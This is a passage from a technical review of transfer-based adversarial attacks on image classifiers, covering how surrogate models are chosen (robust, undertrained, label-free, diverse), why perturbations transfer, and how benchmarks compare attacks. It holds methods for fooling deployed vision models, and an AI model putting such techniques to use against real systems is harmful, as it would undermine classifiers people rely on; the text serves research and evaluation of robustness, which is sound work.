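Overfitting a perturbation to the surrogate normally hurts transfer, but not when the victim has the surrogate's weights. High success on a shared backbone is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on unrelated victims. The backbone study included no attacks on victims built on a different backbone from the attacker's.

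Pulfer and colleagues ran a small test with iBOT as the surrogate. On a classifier built on iBOT itself, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.1% and the momentum attack reduced it to 5.1%. The momentum attack was stronger on all three other backbones, so an attacker who chose between the two by their success on the shared backbone would have picked the one that transfers worse.

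## Why some surrogates transfer better than others

To compare surrogates fairly, a researcher can fix the attack procedure, budget, test images and victims, then measure each surrogate's quality as the drop its attacks cause in the victims' average accuracy. This quality depends on the whole set-up, and changing the budget or the victims can reverse a ranking. In Li and colleagues' twenty-image experiments, for instance, the best prototype surrogate beat a pretrained ResNet-50 at a budget of 25.5 but not at 20.4.

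A surrogate's performance on its own task is a poor guide to how well its attacks transfer. The rotation and jigsaw autoencoders can't classify images at all. Among classifiers, Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found the best surrogates partway through training. They saved a ResNet-18 after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training images and used the saved versions to attack other networks. The version with the lowest loss on held-out images classified 94.29% of them correctly, and I-FGSM through it reduced a GoogLeNet victim's accuracy to 35.42%. The same attack through an earlier version with a higher loss reduced the victim's accuracy to 5.61%.

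### How a step on one model changes another's loss

Let $g_v$ be the gradient of the victim's loss $J_v$ at the clean image, and $g_s$ the gradient that the attacker computes on the surrogate. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the victim's loss changes almost linearly:

$$J_v(x+\delta)\approx J_v(x)+g_v^\top\delta$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_v$ and takes a gradient-sign step on the surrogate instead, so $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. The victim's loss then rises by about

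$$\epsilon\;g_v^\top\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$$

Each pixel value contributes the size of the victim's gradient at that point, counted as positive if the two gradients have the same sign there and negative if they don't. The table shows the contributions for a three-pixel image with victim gradient $(3,\,1,\,-2)$.

| Surrogate gradient | Signs | Rise in the victim's loss | Cosine similarity to the victim's gradient |
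|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | +, +, − | 6ε | 0.98 |
| (2, −1, −1) | +, −, − | 4ε | 0.76 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −, +, + | −4ε | −0.62 |
| (1, 1, −10) | +, +, − | 6ε | 0.64 |

The first surrogate gets every sign right and raises the victim's loss by 6ε, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve to first order. The second gets the least important sign wrong and falls 2ε short of that. The third gets only that sign right, and its perturbation lowers the victim's loss. The fourth has a lower cosine similarity than the second but does better, because it gets every sign right and a sign step ignores the size of the surrogate's gradient entries.

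The gradients of real surrogates and victims agree much less. If the surrogate has the right sign at pixel values that account for a share $a$ of the victim's total absolute gradient, the loss rises $2a-1$ times as much as in a white-box attack. At $a=0.55$ the rise is one tenth as large, so the attacker needs about ten times the budget for the same effect. This helps explain why transfer attacks use budgets of 10 or 16, while white-box attacks do serious damage at 1.

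The derivation also covers label-free surrogates, because only the victim's loss has to involve the correct label. The attacker's $g_s$ can be the gradient of a reconstruction error or a feature distance. The squared feature distance has zero gradient at the clean image, so a researcher would have to compare the surrogate's and victim's gradients after a random start or a few steps into the attack.

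The linear approximation becomes inaccurate for large budgets. Suppose that moving every pixel value by $t$ in some direction changes the victim's loss by $6t-30t^2$, with pixels on a 0–1 scale. At $t=0.01$, the linear estimate is 0.06 and the true rise is 0.057. At $t=0.1$, the estimate is 0.6 but the true rise is only 0.3, and at $t=0.2$ the true rise is zero. An iterative attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient at each step, so the surrogate's and victim's gradients have to agree along the whole path, not just at the clean image. A higher loss also doesn't always change the predicted class.

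### Gradient alignment and unstable losses

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result for several kinds of budget. If the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of each pixel value, the victim's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of $g_v$ is a property of the victim and is the same whichever surrogate the attacker uses. To first order, then, surrogates differ only in $\cos\theta$, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. They add that a classifier with strong regularisation, a penalty during training that favours simple solutions, tends to have small gradients and resist attacks better. The linear approximation also holds for larger perturbations of such a classifier, because its loss curves less.

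Their other measure of a surrogate is how much its loss would change if the attacker trained it again on a different sample of images. They take the variance of the loss at an image over many such training runs:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[J_s(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[J_s(x,y)\big]^2$$

If three training runs give losses of 2, 2 and 2, the variance is zero, while losses of 0, 2 and 4 give a variance of about 2.7. An attack searches for peaks in the surrogate's loss. If these peaks move whenever the training set changes, the peak it finds is probably specific to the surrogate's training set and absent from the victim's loss.

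Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from linear models to neural networks. In the digit test, the models had to tell eights from nines. The surrogate and the victim trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits each, and the researchers repeated the test ten times with different splits. Surrogates with better alignment transferred better. Simpler versions of the same kind of model typically made better surrogates, because their loss varied less.

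These were small models on mostly easy tasks. Demontis and colleagues also warn that the variance is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so it can't show whether an autoencoder should beat a contrastive network. Alignment can be compared across algorithms, but it is almost a restatement of transfer, since attacks with small perturbations transfer because the gradients align. It doesn't explain why some ways of training give a network gradients like the victim's. An attacker also can't measure alignment with an unknown victim, and would have to measure it with other models instead.

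### Shared non-robust features

One possible reason is that independently trained networks learn the same fragile patterns from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

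$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose a classifier has to separate dogs from teapots, and a feature that responds to ears has an average $y f(x)$ of 0.8. If the worst perturbation lowers this by 0.3, the feature is still useful at 0.5. A fine pattern in the fur might average 0.6 but drop by 1.0 under attack, to −0.4, and would then indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training does not favor ears over fur patterns, because it rewards any feature that predicts the label.

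Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They chose a new class for each training image by a fixed rule, perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. For example, an image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Normal training gives 95.3% and 96.6%. A classifier that relied on the visible content of the training images would have learned wrong answers, so this one must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

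In a variant with randomly chosen new classes, accuracy was higher, at 63.3% and 87.9%. The variant is slightly weaker evidence because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, a little of its accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the perturbations.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" perturbed images to fool a ResNet-50, relabelled them with the classes it was fooled into predicting, and trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary classifiers of that architecture. This is what one would expect if transfer comes from shared non-robust features, but the evidence is only a correlation across five architectures.

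Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features. Those examples don't transfer, and a classifier can't learn anything general from them. Shared features therefore can't explain every adversarial example, but the result strengthens the link between shared features and the examples that do transfer.

### Slightly robust surrogates

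Several experiments suggest that a little adversarial training makes a classifier a better surrogate. If transfer depends on non-robust features, we would expect it to make the surrogate worse, because adversarial training discourages a classifier from using those features.

The definitions suggest an explanation, because whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget. Suppose a feature starts at an average of 0.6 and each 1/255 of perturbation can lower it by 0.1. A surrogate trained at 2/255 can still rely on this feature, because its average stays at 0.4 or higher. A surrogate trained at 8/255 could not rely on it, because the average could fall to −0.2. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can lower it to −1.0. A slightly robust surrogate loses only the most fragile features, so an attack on it has to target more robust ones, which other networks may be more likely to share.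 On this account, the best training budget is small and depends on the attack budget. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the more robust features are more widely shared.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports the idea that robust and non-robust features are entangled. A perturbation that looks meaningless to people can still be related to features they recognize. If so, attacking a surrogate's more robust features may also disturb the non-robust features that an ordinary victim model uses. The study reports that this relationship can motivate highly effective targeted transfer attacks.

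In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) directly compared ordinary surrogates with robust ones, meaning those trained adversarially. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a budget of 2/255, and tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and a robust version. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. At an attack budget of 16, the ordinary victims' average accuracy was 26.58% with robust surrogates and 32.88% with ordinary ones.

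Adversarial training improved all four surrogates, by 3 to 12 points on average against ordinary victims. The robust version did worse in only 5 of the 32 pairings, and three of those paired close relatives, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. A surrogate that closely resembles the victim probably shares even its most fragile features, so losing them in adversarial training makes its attacks transfer less well.

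To explain the improvement, Awad and colleagues examined which parts of an image most affect the network's output. In a picture of an ostrich, the head, body and legs most affected the output of the robust DenseNet-121, while feather texture and patches of background most affected that of the ordinary one. They conclude that robust networks use more meaningful features, which more models share. The evidence for this is weak because it consists of a few example pictures.

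The comparison is also uneven because Awad and colleagues trained the robust models themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones. The two groups may therefore differ in how their training images were altered and how long they were trained, as well as in robustness. Awad and colleagues stopped training the robust convolutional networks early, based on the loss on held-out, unperturbed images, and early stopping can itself improve a surrogate. Training ordinary versions with the same recipe would separate these effects from that of robustness.

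### The dispute over robust surrogates

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, seem to contradict this result. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of defences. They used its least robust, median and most robust models as defended surrogates.

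The next table compares how many percentage points of accuracy the victim models lost on ImageNet in the two studies. For the defended surrogate of Fenaux and colleagues, it uses the median model.

| Study | Attack budget (0–255) | Victims | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 16 | Ordinary | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Awad and colleagues | 16 | Robust | 16.2 | 51.2 |
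| Fenaux and colleagues | 4 | Ordinary | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 4 | Robust | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust victims. Against ordinary victims, robust surrogates were slightly better in one study and much worse in the other.

Different degrees of robustness could account for this. The four robust surrogates of Awad and colleagues are only slightly robust, since a white-box attack at 4/255 leaves them with 7% to 14% accuracy. The attacker's budget of 16 is also eight times the budget used to train them. RobustBench, by contrast, ranks ImageNet models by how well they withstand attacks at 4/255, and Fenaux and colleagues attacked with that same budget. Their attacker was therefore looking for a useful perturbation with a surrogate built to resist perturbations of that size.

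LGV, one of the nine attacks, provides some support for this explanation. It first trains the surrogate further with a high learning rate, which changes the weights in large steps. Fenaux and colleagues believe this removes much of the surrogate's robustness. On CIFAR-10, LGV with the most robust surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary victims by 89.5 points, almost as much as the 92.5 points with ordinary surrogates. The average drop over all nine attacks with the most robust surrogate was only 22.2 points.

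Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether how robust a surrogate is affects how well attacks transfer from it. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each pick as a surrogate to attack all the other defended models. Across the ten surrogates, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that a defended surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor.

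But the correlations were calculated from ten surrogates, not 68. With so few, even a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation also misses a pattern in which transfer first rises with robustness and then falls, which is the pattern expected from the argument about slight robustness. All the victims were defended, so the test can't show which surrogate works best against undefended ones.

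The two findings therefore cover different ranges of robustness. Awad and colleagues compared non-robust models with slightly robust ones, while the correlation test compared models built as defences, which were robust to different degrees. A researcher could settle the dispute by training one architecture with budgets from 0 to 8/255, then using each version as the surrogate to attack the same ordinary and robust victims at attack budgets of both 4 and 16.

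Another concern is the large attack budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a perturbation at 16/255 can ruin an image for many models at once, even if those models share no particular weakness, and recommend 4/255 for untargeted tests. General damage can't fully explain the results of Awad and colleagues, since ordinary surrogates had the same budget and did far less harm to robust victims. It could still explain part of the gain if perturbations from robust surrogates damage images more.

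### Undertrained surrogates

Stopping training early improves a surrogate with much less computation. Miller and Vosoughi trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes each and attacked five separately trained victims with a budget of 12.75. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, I-FGSM reduced the victims' average accuracy to 25.2% using the fully trained version and to 3.1% using the best earlier version. Adding momentum lowered the first figure to 18.6% but hardly changed the second.

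They chose the best earlier version by its success against the victims, which an attacker can't do. But for most of the attacks, the same version worked best against all the victims, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models.

The gain was smaller on ImageNet. Across all 25 combinations of surrogate and victim, the momentum attack reduced the victims' accuracy to an average of 13.3% with the best earlier versions of the surrogates and 18.3% with the fully trained ones. Earlier versions of MobileNet v2 were no better as surrogates than the fully trained one.

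Miller and Vosoughi propose two causes. One is gradient alignment, which they measured as the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients on clean images. For every pair of models, victim accuracy was lower when alignment was higher. But alignment often stayed high late in training, after transfer had worsened, so alignment can't be the whole explanation.

The other proposed cause is curvature, or how quickly the surrogate's loss gradient changes around an image. Strong curvature creates local peaks where an attack can get stuck, and the victim often lacks these peaks. In all five architectures, curvature was lower at the point in training where attacks transferred best than at the end of training. That point was also a local minimum of curvature for every architecture except MobileNet v2, which benefited least from early stopping. Momentum improved the attack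 more where curvature was higher, with an average correlation of 0.86, which fits this explanation because momentum helps an attack escape local peaks.

A regression on alignment, curvature and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in victim accuracy. Miller and Vosoughi report very small p-values for it, but these overstate the certainty because many of the data points are versions of the same network saved at different times, so they aren't independent.

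The number of training steps may not matter in itself, either. Miller and Vosoughi cut the learning rate to a tenth after 30 passes, and alignment rose sharply just after that. In a doctoral thesis, Gubri trained surrogates to reach flat regions, where the loss is less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. Training this way always worked better than early stopping, by up to 47 percentage points of success rate. Early stopping may therefore help mainly because it ends training before the network settles into a sharp region.

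Miller and Vosoughi found no benefit from early stopping in robust models. Adversarial training may already smooth the loss enough that early stopping adds nothing, which would make the two methods partly interchangeable.

### Flat regions and diverse surrogates

The flatness Gubri describes is in the surrogate's weight space. An attacker can also look for flatness around the adversarial image. If a small change to the image would make the attack fail on the surrogate, the attack will probably also fail on a slightly different network.

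Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let $\hat R_S(x')$ be the attack's average loss over the surrogates at hand, defined so that a low value means a successful attack. Let $R_T(x')$ be its expected loss over all the victims the attacker might face. In outline, the theorem is

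$$R_T(x')-\hat R_S(x')\;\le\;\text{sharpness penalty}+\text{model-discrepancy penalty}$$

The first penalty is small if the attack's loss is flat at $x'$, and the second is small if the surrogates resemble the possible victims in ways that matter to the attack. An attacker should therefore use surrogates diverse enough to represent the victims, and look for an image that fools all of them and around which the loss is flat.

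The theorem treats surrogates and victims as random draws from two distributions of models. To compare the distributions, it assumes that a single architecture, with suitable weights, can represent every model in both. This assumption is mathematically convenient but is little help in judging how different a real ResNet is from a real transformer. The attacker also can't calculate the second penalty, because it depends on the unknown victims. Choosing diverse surrogates is a reasonable way to reduce this penalty but doesn't guarantee that it is small.

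The guarantee may also be weak in practice. Zheng and colleagues build on the PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds how far a model's average loss on $n$ samples can fall below its true average. For losses between 0 and 1, it adds at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. When the samples are surrogates, four of them and a 5% chance of failure give a margin of about 0.85, which leaves the bound almost useless. With 1,000 surrogates it is about 0.07. Few attackers have that many, so the theorem is better as a guide to designing attacks than as a promise that a particular one will transfer. It is also only an upper limit on failure, so a sharper attack can still transfer well.

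DRAP, the attack based on the theorem, uses a varied set of surrogates. For each surrogate, it finds a small change to the current adversarial image that weakens the attack, then updates the image so that it still works despite these changes. Sun and colleagues used a similar idea to allow for errors in their surrogate's weights. Zheng and colleagues report that DRAP outperformed 23 other attacks and that flatness and diversity both contributed.

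### Which causes apply to label-free surrogates

Demontis, Ilyas, Miller, Awad, Fenaux and their colleagues studied surrogates trained with labels. Their conclusions about alignment, unstable losses and shared non-robust features may also apply to label-free surrogates, but they didn't test that.

The shared-features explanation is the hardest to apply to surrogates trained without labels. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature by its relation to the label, but training without labels doesn't directly reward a network for learning a fur pattern that separates dogs from teapots. The network may still learn the pattern if it helps to restore an image or match two crops. Contrastive training could also remove the pattern, because blurring one of two views teaches the network to ignore fine detail. This might be part of the reason plain SimSiam was a poor surrogate, but not all of it, since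 CDTA also filters out fine detail during training and transfers much better.

Alignment would be easier to check, since the first-order result holds for any surrogate gradient. A researcher could compare the gradients of plain SimSiam, CDTA's modified version and a ResNet-50 trained with labels against those of the same victim models, starting from the same random noise. If alignment is the main reason some surrogates transfer better, the three should rank in the same order by alignment as by success rate.

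There is direct evidence that slight robustness helps, since Malik and colleagues' label-free autoencoders worked best with the smallest training budget. Larger budgets smoothed the loss further but weakened the attacks, so a smoother surrogate isn't always better.

The benefit of a robust surrogate may also depend on the attack. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, BIA, whose objective needs no labels, barely harmed defended ImageNet victims with any surrogate. The victims lost 0.95 points with ordinary surrogates and nothing with the median defended surrogate. This is only weak evidence about attacks that disturb features, because the surrogates were classifiers and the budget of 4 was small for BIA.

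The evidence on undertraining is mixed. Miller and Vosoughi also tested TAP, an attack that increases the distance between clean and perturbed features. Undertraining the ResNet-18 surrogate lowered the victims' accuracy under TAP from 23.6% to 14.0%, so the benefit isn't limited to attacks on a class loss. But Malik and colleagues' label-free surrogates improved with longer training. Those surrogates were adversarially trained, and Miller and Vosoughi found no benefit from undertraining robust classifiers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

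Wu and colleagues' gain from combining DINO and MAE is ambiguous evidence that diversity helps transfer. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that surrogates and victims are classifiers for the same task.

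## Measuring transfer to classifiers and to defended classifiers

Published tests of transfer differ in the budget, the victims, how they count successes, the number of attack steps and what the attacker knows about the victim's data. Several of these can change a success rate by tens of percentage points, so a fair comparison of surrogates has to hold them fixed. It also has to report the victims' accuracy on clean images, especially for defended victims, because many defences themselves cause errors.

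### Which images count

Success rates that count all images, such as those of Wang, Ge and colleagues, include the victim's ordinary mistakes, which can make them misleading for defended models. For example, suppose we run the same attack on 1,000 images against an ordinary victim and a defended one, and the images each victim misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

| | Ordinary victim | Defended victim |
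|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, fooled by the attack | 160 | 30 |
| Success rate, all images | 36% | 43% |
| Success rate, initially correct images only | 20% | 5% |

The defended classifier looks easier to fool than the undefended one when the success rate is computed over all images, but it is four times harder to fool when only images classified correctly before the attack are counted. The second rate leaves out the 200 extra errors that the defence causes on clean images, so readers also need the clean accuracy to judge the defence.

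In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, testing 500 images that every surrogate and every victim in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. This removes clean errors and gives all models the same images. But images that every model classifies correctly are probably easier than average, so they may also be harder to attack successfully.

### Why results at different budgets can't be ranked together

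Attacks from label-free surrogates mostly use a budget of 25.5 (the twenty-image studies), 16 (CDTA and PGA) or 10 (dSVA). Success rates at one budget can't be converted to another with a fixed factor, because changing the budget affects some attacks more than others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate for several attacks on undefended ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network), ViT-B and Swin-B (both transformers). The table gives average success rates.

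| Attack | Untargeted, budget 16 (%) | Untargeted, budget 4 (%) | Targeted, budget 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

PGD keeps almost half of its success rate at the smaller budget, while BFA keeps about an eighth. BFA is slightly ahead of MEF and AWT at a budget of 16 but behind both at 4. The ranking of two label-free surrogates could easily change in the same way if one study tested its surrogate at 25.5 and the other at 10.

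Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a budget of 16 can simply spoil the image. As support, they note that plain PGD reached 78.5% at this budget when computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B instead of the ordinary ResNet-50. This shows how much the surrogate matters, but it doesn't prove their point, since a robust surrogate may also have learned features that other models share. The drop at a budget of 4 doesn't prove it either, because a smaller budget weakens every attack. The targeted results are better evidence, because a spoiled image rarely ends up in one particular class and only OPS still succeeds on more than 2% of images in the targeted test.

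A random-noise control would measure the effect of distortion more directly. The tester would randomly add the full budget to each pixel value or subtract it, and record how much accuracy falls. Only the additional fall under the real attack would be due to the surrogate. The control matters most at a budget of 25.5, where distortion alone is most likely to cause errors.

The 2020 study contains a rough substitute for this control. At a budget of 25.5, perturbations from Li, Guo and Chen's small classifier did far less damage than those from their rotation surrogate, so perturbation size alone probably doesn't explain most of the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the small classifier's perturbations may have used less of the budget, and coarse patterns may harm recognition more than fine ones.

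A better control would give each image a perturbation computed for a different image, with similar size and texture but not tailored to the image it is added to. If accuracy fell as far as it does with each image's own perturbation, the attack would be adding a generic pattern that harms almost any image. That would still be useful to an attacker, but it would be little evidence that the surrogate had captured the image's content.

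### Which victims, and which version of them

An attack's ranking can depend on the mix of victim models. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested AGS and dSVA, two attacks whose surrogates learned without labels, on four convolutional networks and four transformers. The attacks nearly tied on the convolutional networks, where AGS averaged 82.1% and dSVA 84.5%. On the transformers, AGS averaged 33.5% and dSVA 53.0%. The 2020 no-box study tested only convolutional victims, so it could not have found this difference.

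A network's name doesn't fully specify the victim, because the same network can have different weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, has released new ResNet weights that were trained with stronger image alterations and are harder to fool, and they recommend using these weights in future tests. Different weights might help explain why dSVA fooled a ResNet-50 on 81.7% of images at a budget of 10 in its own paper but on only 68.0% at the larger budget of 16 in the benchmark.

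The two 2026 studies also report different results for OPS, an attack that averages gradients over many random transformations. Both used a ResNet-50 to compute the attack, with ten steps, a budget of 16 and images from the same collection. Wang, Ge and colleagues report success rates of 90.6% on a ViT and 96.3% on a Swin transformer, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 65.0% and 67.2%.

The counting rules differ, but they can't explain a gap this large. The ViT would have to misclassify about 73% of clean images for 65.0% on initially correct images to become 90.6% on all images. The step size, the model weights and the exact versions of the victims are more likely causes. Two papers' results are therefore not necessarily comparable even if they use the same budget.

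Results can also differ because some studies pass unrounded perturbed pixel values directly to the victim, although a real attacker would normally have to send an image file with whole-number values from 0 to 255. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG files before testing. JPEG is the stricter test because its compression can remove part of the perturbation.

### How long the attack runs

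The benchmark gives untargeted iterative attacks ten steps, while the 2020 no-box attack takes 300. Suya and colleagues argue that these fixed step counts matter little to an attacker, who wants the highest success rate within the time available. They tested eleven targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 and found that most kept improving after the usual 40 steps. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and its longer run still took less time than 40 steps of the slower Admix-FGSM.

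Comparing attacks by time instead of steps can also change their ranking. MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but each of its steps took about half as long, so it did better when both had the same amount of time. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, or giving each attack the same running time if computing power is limited.

An attacker has no sure way to know when to stop, and watching only the surrogates may lead them to stop too early against one victim and too late against another. In these tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the victim kept rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogates' loss kept growing.

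A time limit on attacks that use label-free surrogates should include the time spent training the surrogates. The twenty-image methods need a new surrogate for every small batch, so a fair comparison also has to state how many images the attacker wants to perturb.

### What the attacker already knows about the victim

Many transfer tests give the attacker help that a real attacker might not have. Jalwana and colleagues surveyed 18 earlier techniques and found that the surrogate's training data overlapped with the victim's in nearly all of them, and that the class labels overlapped in all 18.

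To measure how much this helps, they wrote a program that downloaded about two million pictures for ImageNet's class names from Flickr, Google and similar sources. They chose 25 categories, removed wrong pictures by hand, and trained surrogate classifiers on about 1,000 images per category. They then trained a generator to turn random noise into universal perturbations that fooled a group of these surrogates. The victims were three classifiers trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the results when the surrogates were also ImageNet classifiers.

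| Surrogates in the group | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

The figures are percentage drops in the victims' average accuracy. The drops are 4 to 14 points larger with ImageNet surrogates than with the 25-class surrogates. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the victim's data and classes leads studies to overestimate transfer.

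This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The ImageNet surrogates learned from over a million images and the others from about 25,000, so the ImageNet ones may have been better surrogates regardless of what the victims had trained on. Training surrogates on the full two million downloaded pictures would separate the two explanations, since the attacker would then have plenty of data but none of the victim's. Jalwana and colleagues also don't state the perturbation budget, which makes the drops hard to compare with other results.

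The effect of the number of classes is less clear. More classes in the surrogates helped in three of the four direct comparisons, but going from 14 to 25 slightly weakened the last group. When the researchers reversed the roles and used ImageNet models to attack their own classifiers, victims with two classes lost 31% of their accuracy on average and those with 25 classes about 50%. They conclude that two-class models are more robust, but the two-class victims faced groups of one to three surrogates and the others groups of three or four. With the same three surrogates, the drops were 33.79% for two classes, 43.87% for 14 and 27.31% for 25, which shows no trend. A two-class model also has less accuracy to lose before it is only guessing.

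A surrogate's training data can still overlap with the victim's when the surrogate is trained without labels. Suya and colleagues classify a downloaded surrogate by the data its developers trained it on, so dSVA has complete overlap with its ImageNet victims. The twenty-image attacks do too, because Suya and colleagues count images from the same distribution as the victim's training set, even if the two sets share no images. A surrogate trained on paintings has much less overlap, which makes it a better test of what an outsider could do.

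Attackers can also gain information about the victim models through the choice of settings. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) criticises targeted attacks that supposedly need no data, because their designers often chose the settings that worked best on the victims. It also criticises targeted attacks that learn from large image collections, because they often use the victims' own training or test data. A black-box attacker is not supposed to have either kind of information. The criticism about settings applies to some untargeted attacks on label-free surrogates too, since the CDTA and dSVA studies both chose settings by their success on the victims.

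Liu and colleagues avoid this by tuning on the surrogate alone. They attack the surrogate with a candidate set of image transformations, then check whether the attack still works when they put a simple transformation, such as a rotation, in front of the surrogate. The altered surrogate stands in for an unknown victim. Their attack had an average targeted success rate of 83.0% at a budget of 16, 14.2 points higher than the best earlier transformation method. Useful settings can therefore be found without feedback from the victim. However, they still allow a surrogate trained on the same kind of data as the victim, so their rule prevents only some of the leakage.

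A fair baseline assumes the same attacker knowledge as the new attack. Suya and colleagues examined an attack that uses both queries and surrogates and needed 1,242 queries per image on average. Its designers had compared it with Square Attack, which used no surrogates and needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues first tried a transfer attack from the same surrogates, and ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed, the average fell to 117. Similarly, a label-free surrogate may beat an older method because it had more images or a better attack procedure.

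### Label-free surrogates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues sort attacks into six categories and test them under common settings. The designers of several newer attacks had not compared them with older attacks that turned out to be stronger. For instance, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM did worse than the earlier VMI-FGSM.

The benchmark includes two label-free surrogates: the DINO and MAE pair used by dSVA, and the contrastive surrogate used by AGS. It doesn't test the rotation and jigsaw autoencoders, adversarial pixel restoration or CDTA, although the survey part mentions CDTA. The table gives average success rates on undefended victims, excluding ResNet-50 because most of the attacks use it as the surrogate.

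| Attack | Surrogate | Labels in surrogate training | Three convolutional victims (%) | Four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | ResNet-50 | Yes | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| AGS | Own contrastive model | No | 84.8 | 33.5 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | No | 90.0 | 53.0 |
| CDA | ResNet-50 | Yes | 97.8 | 60.8 |
| LTP | ResNet-50 | Yes | 99.0 | 78.9 |
| DRA | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Yes | 96.5 | 82.0 |
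| OPS | ResNet-50 | Yes | 98.7 | 94.8 |

AGS offers the most direct comparison between surrogates. The benchmark uses the momentum attack by default for attacks of this type, so the first two rows appear to differ mainly in the surrogate. The label-free surrogate does better than the ordinary classifier in the first row, by 35 points on convolutional victims and 11 points on transformers. But DRA, which fine-tunes an ordinary classifier so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data more closely, improves on the first row by much more.

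dSVA does worse here than in its own paper, where it beat CDA on average. In the benchmark, CDA and LTP are ahead on both groups of victims. The budget, the victims and the surrogate for CDA all differ between the two studies, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show that dSVA's lead depends on the test.

Wang, Ge and colleagues advise against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can often combine them. OPS, for example, improves how an attack computes its gradients, and might also help an attack that uses a label-free surrogate. They also warn that many of the strongest attacks compute gradients for many copies of the image at each step. OPS's lead therefore comes partly from using more computation.

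### How the defences work

The benchmark also includes five defended victims. Of the defences below, only *adversarial training* changes the classifier's weights to resist perturbations without altering its input. The classifier usually loses some accuracy on clean images, because some of the fragile patterns it learns to ignore were useful.

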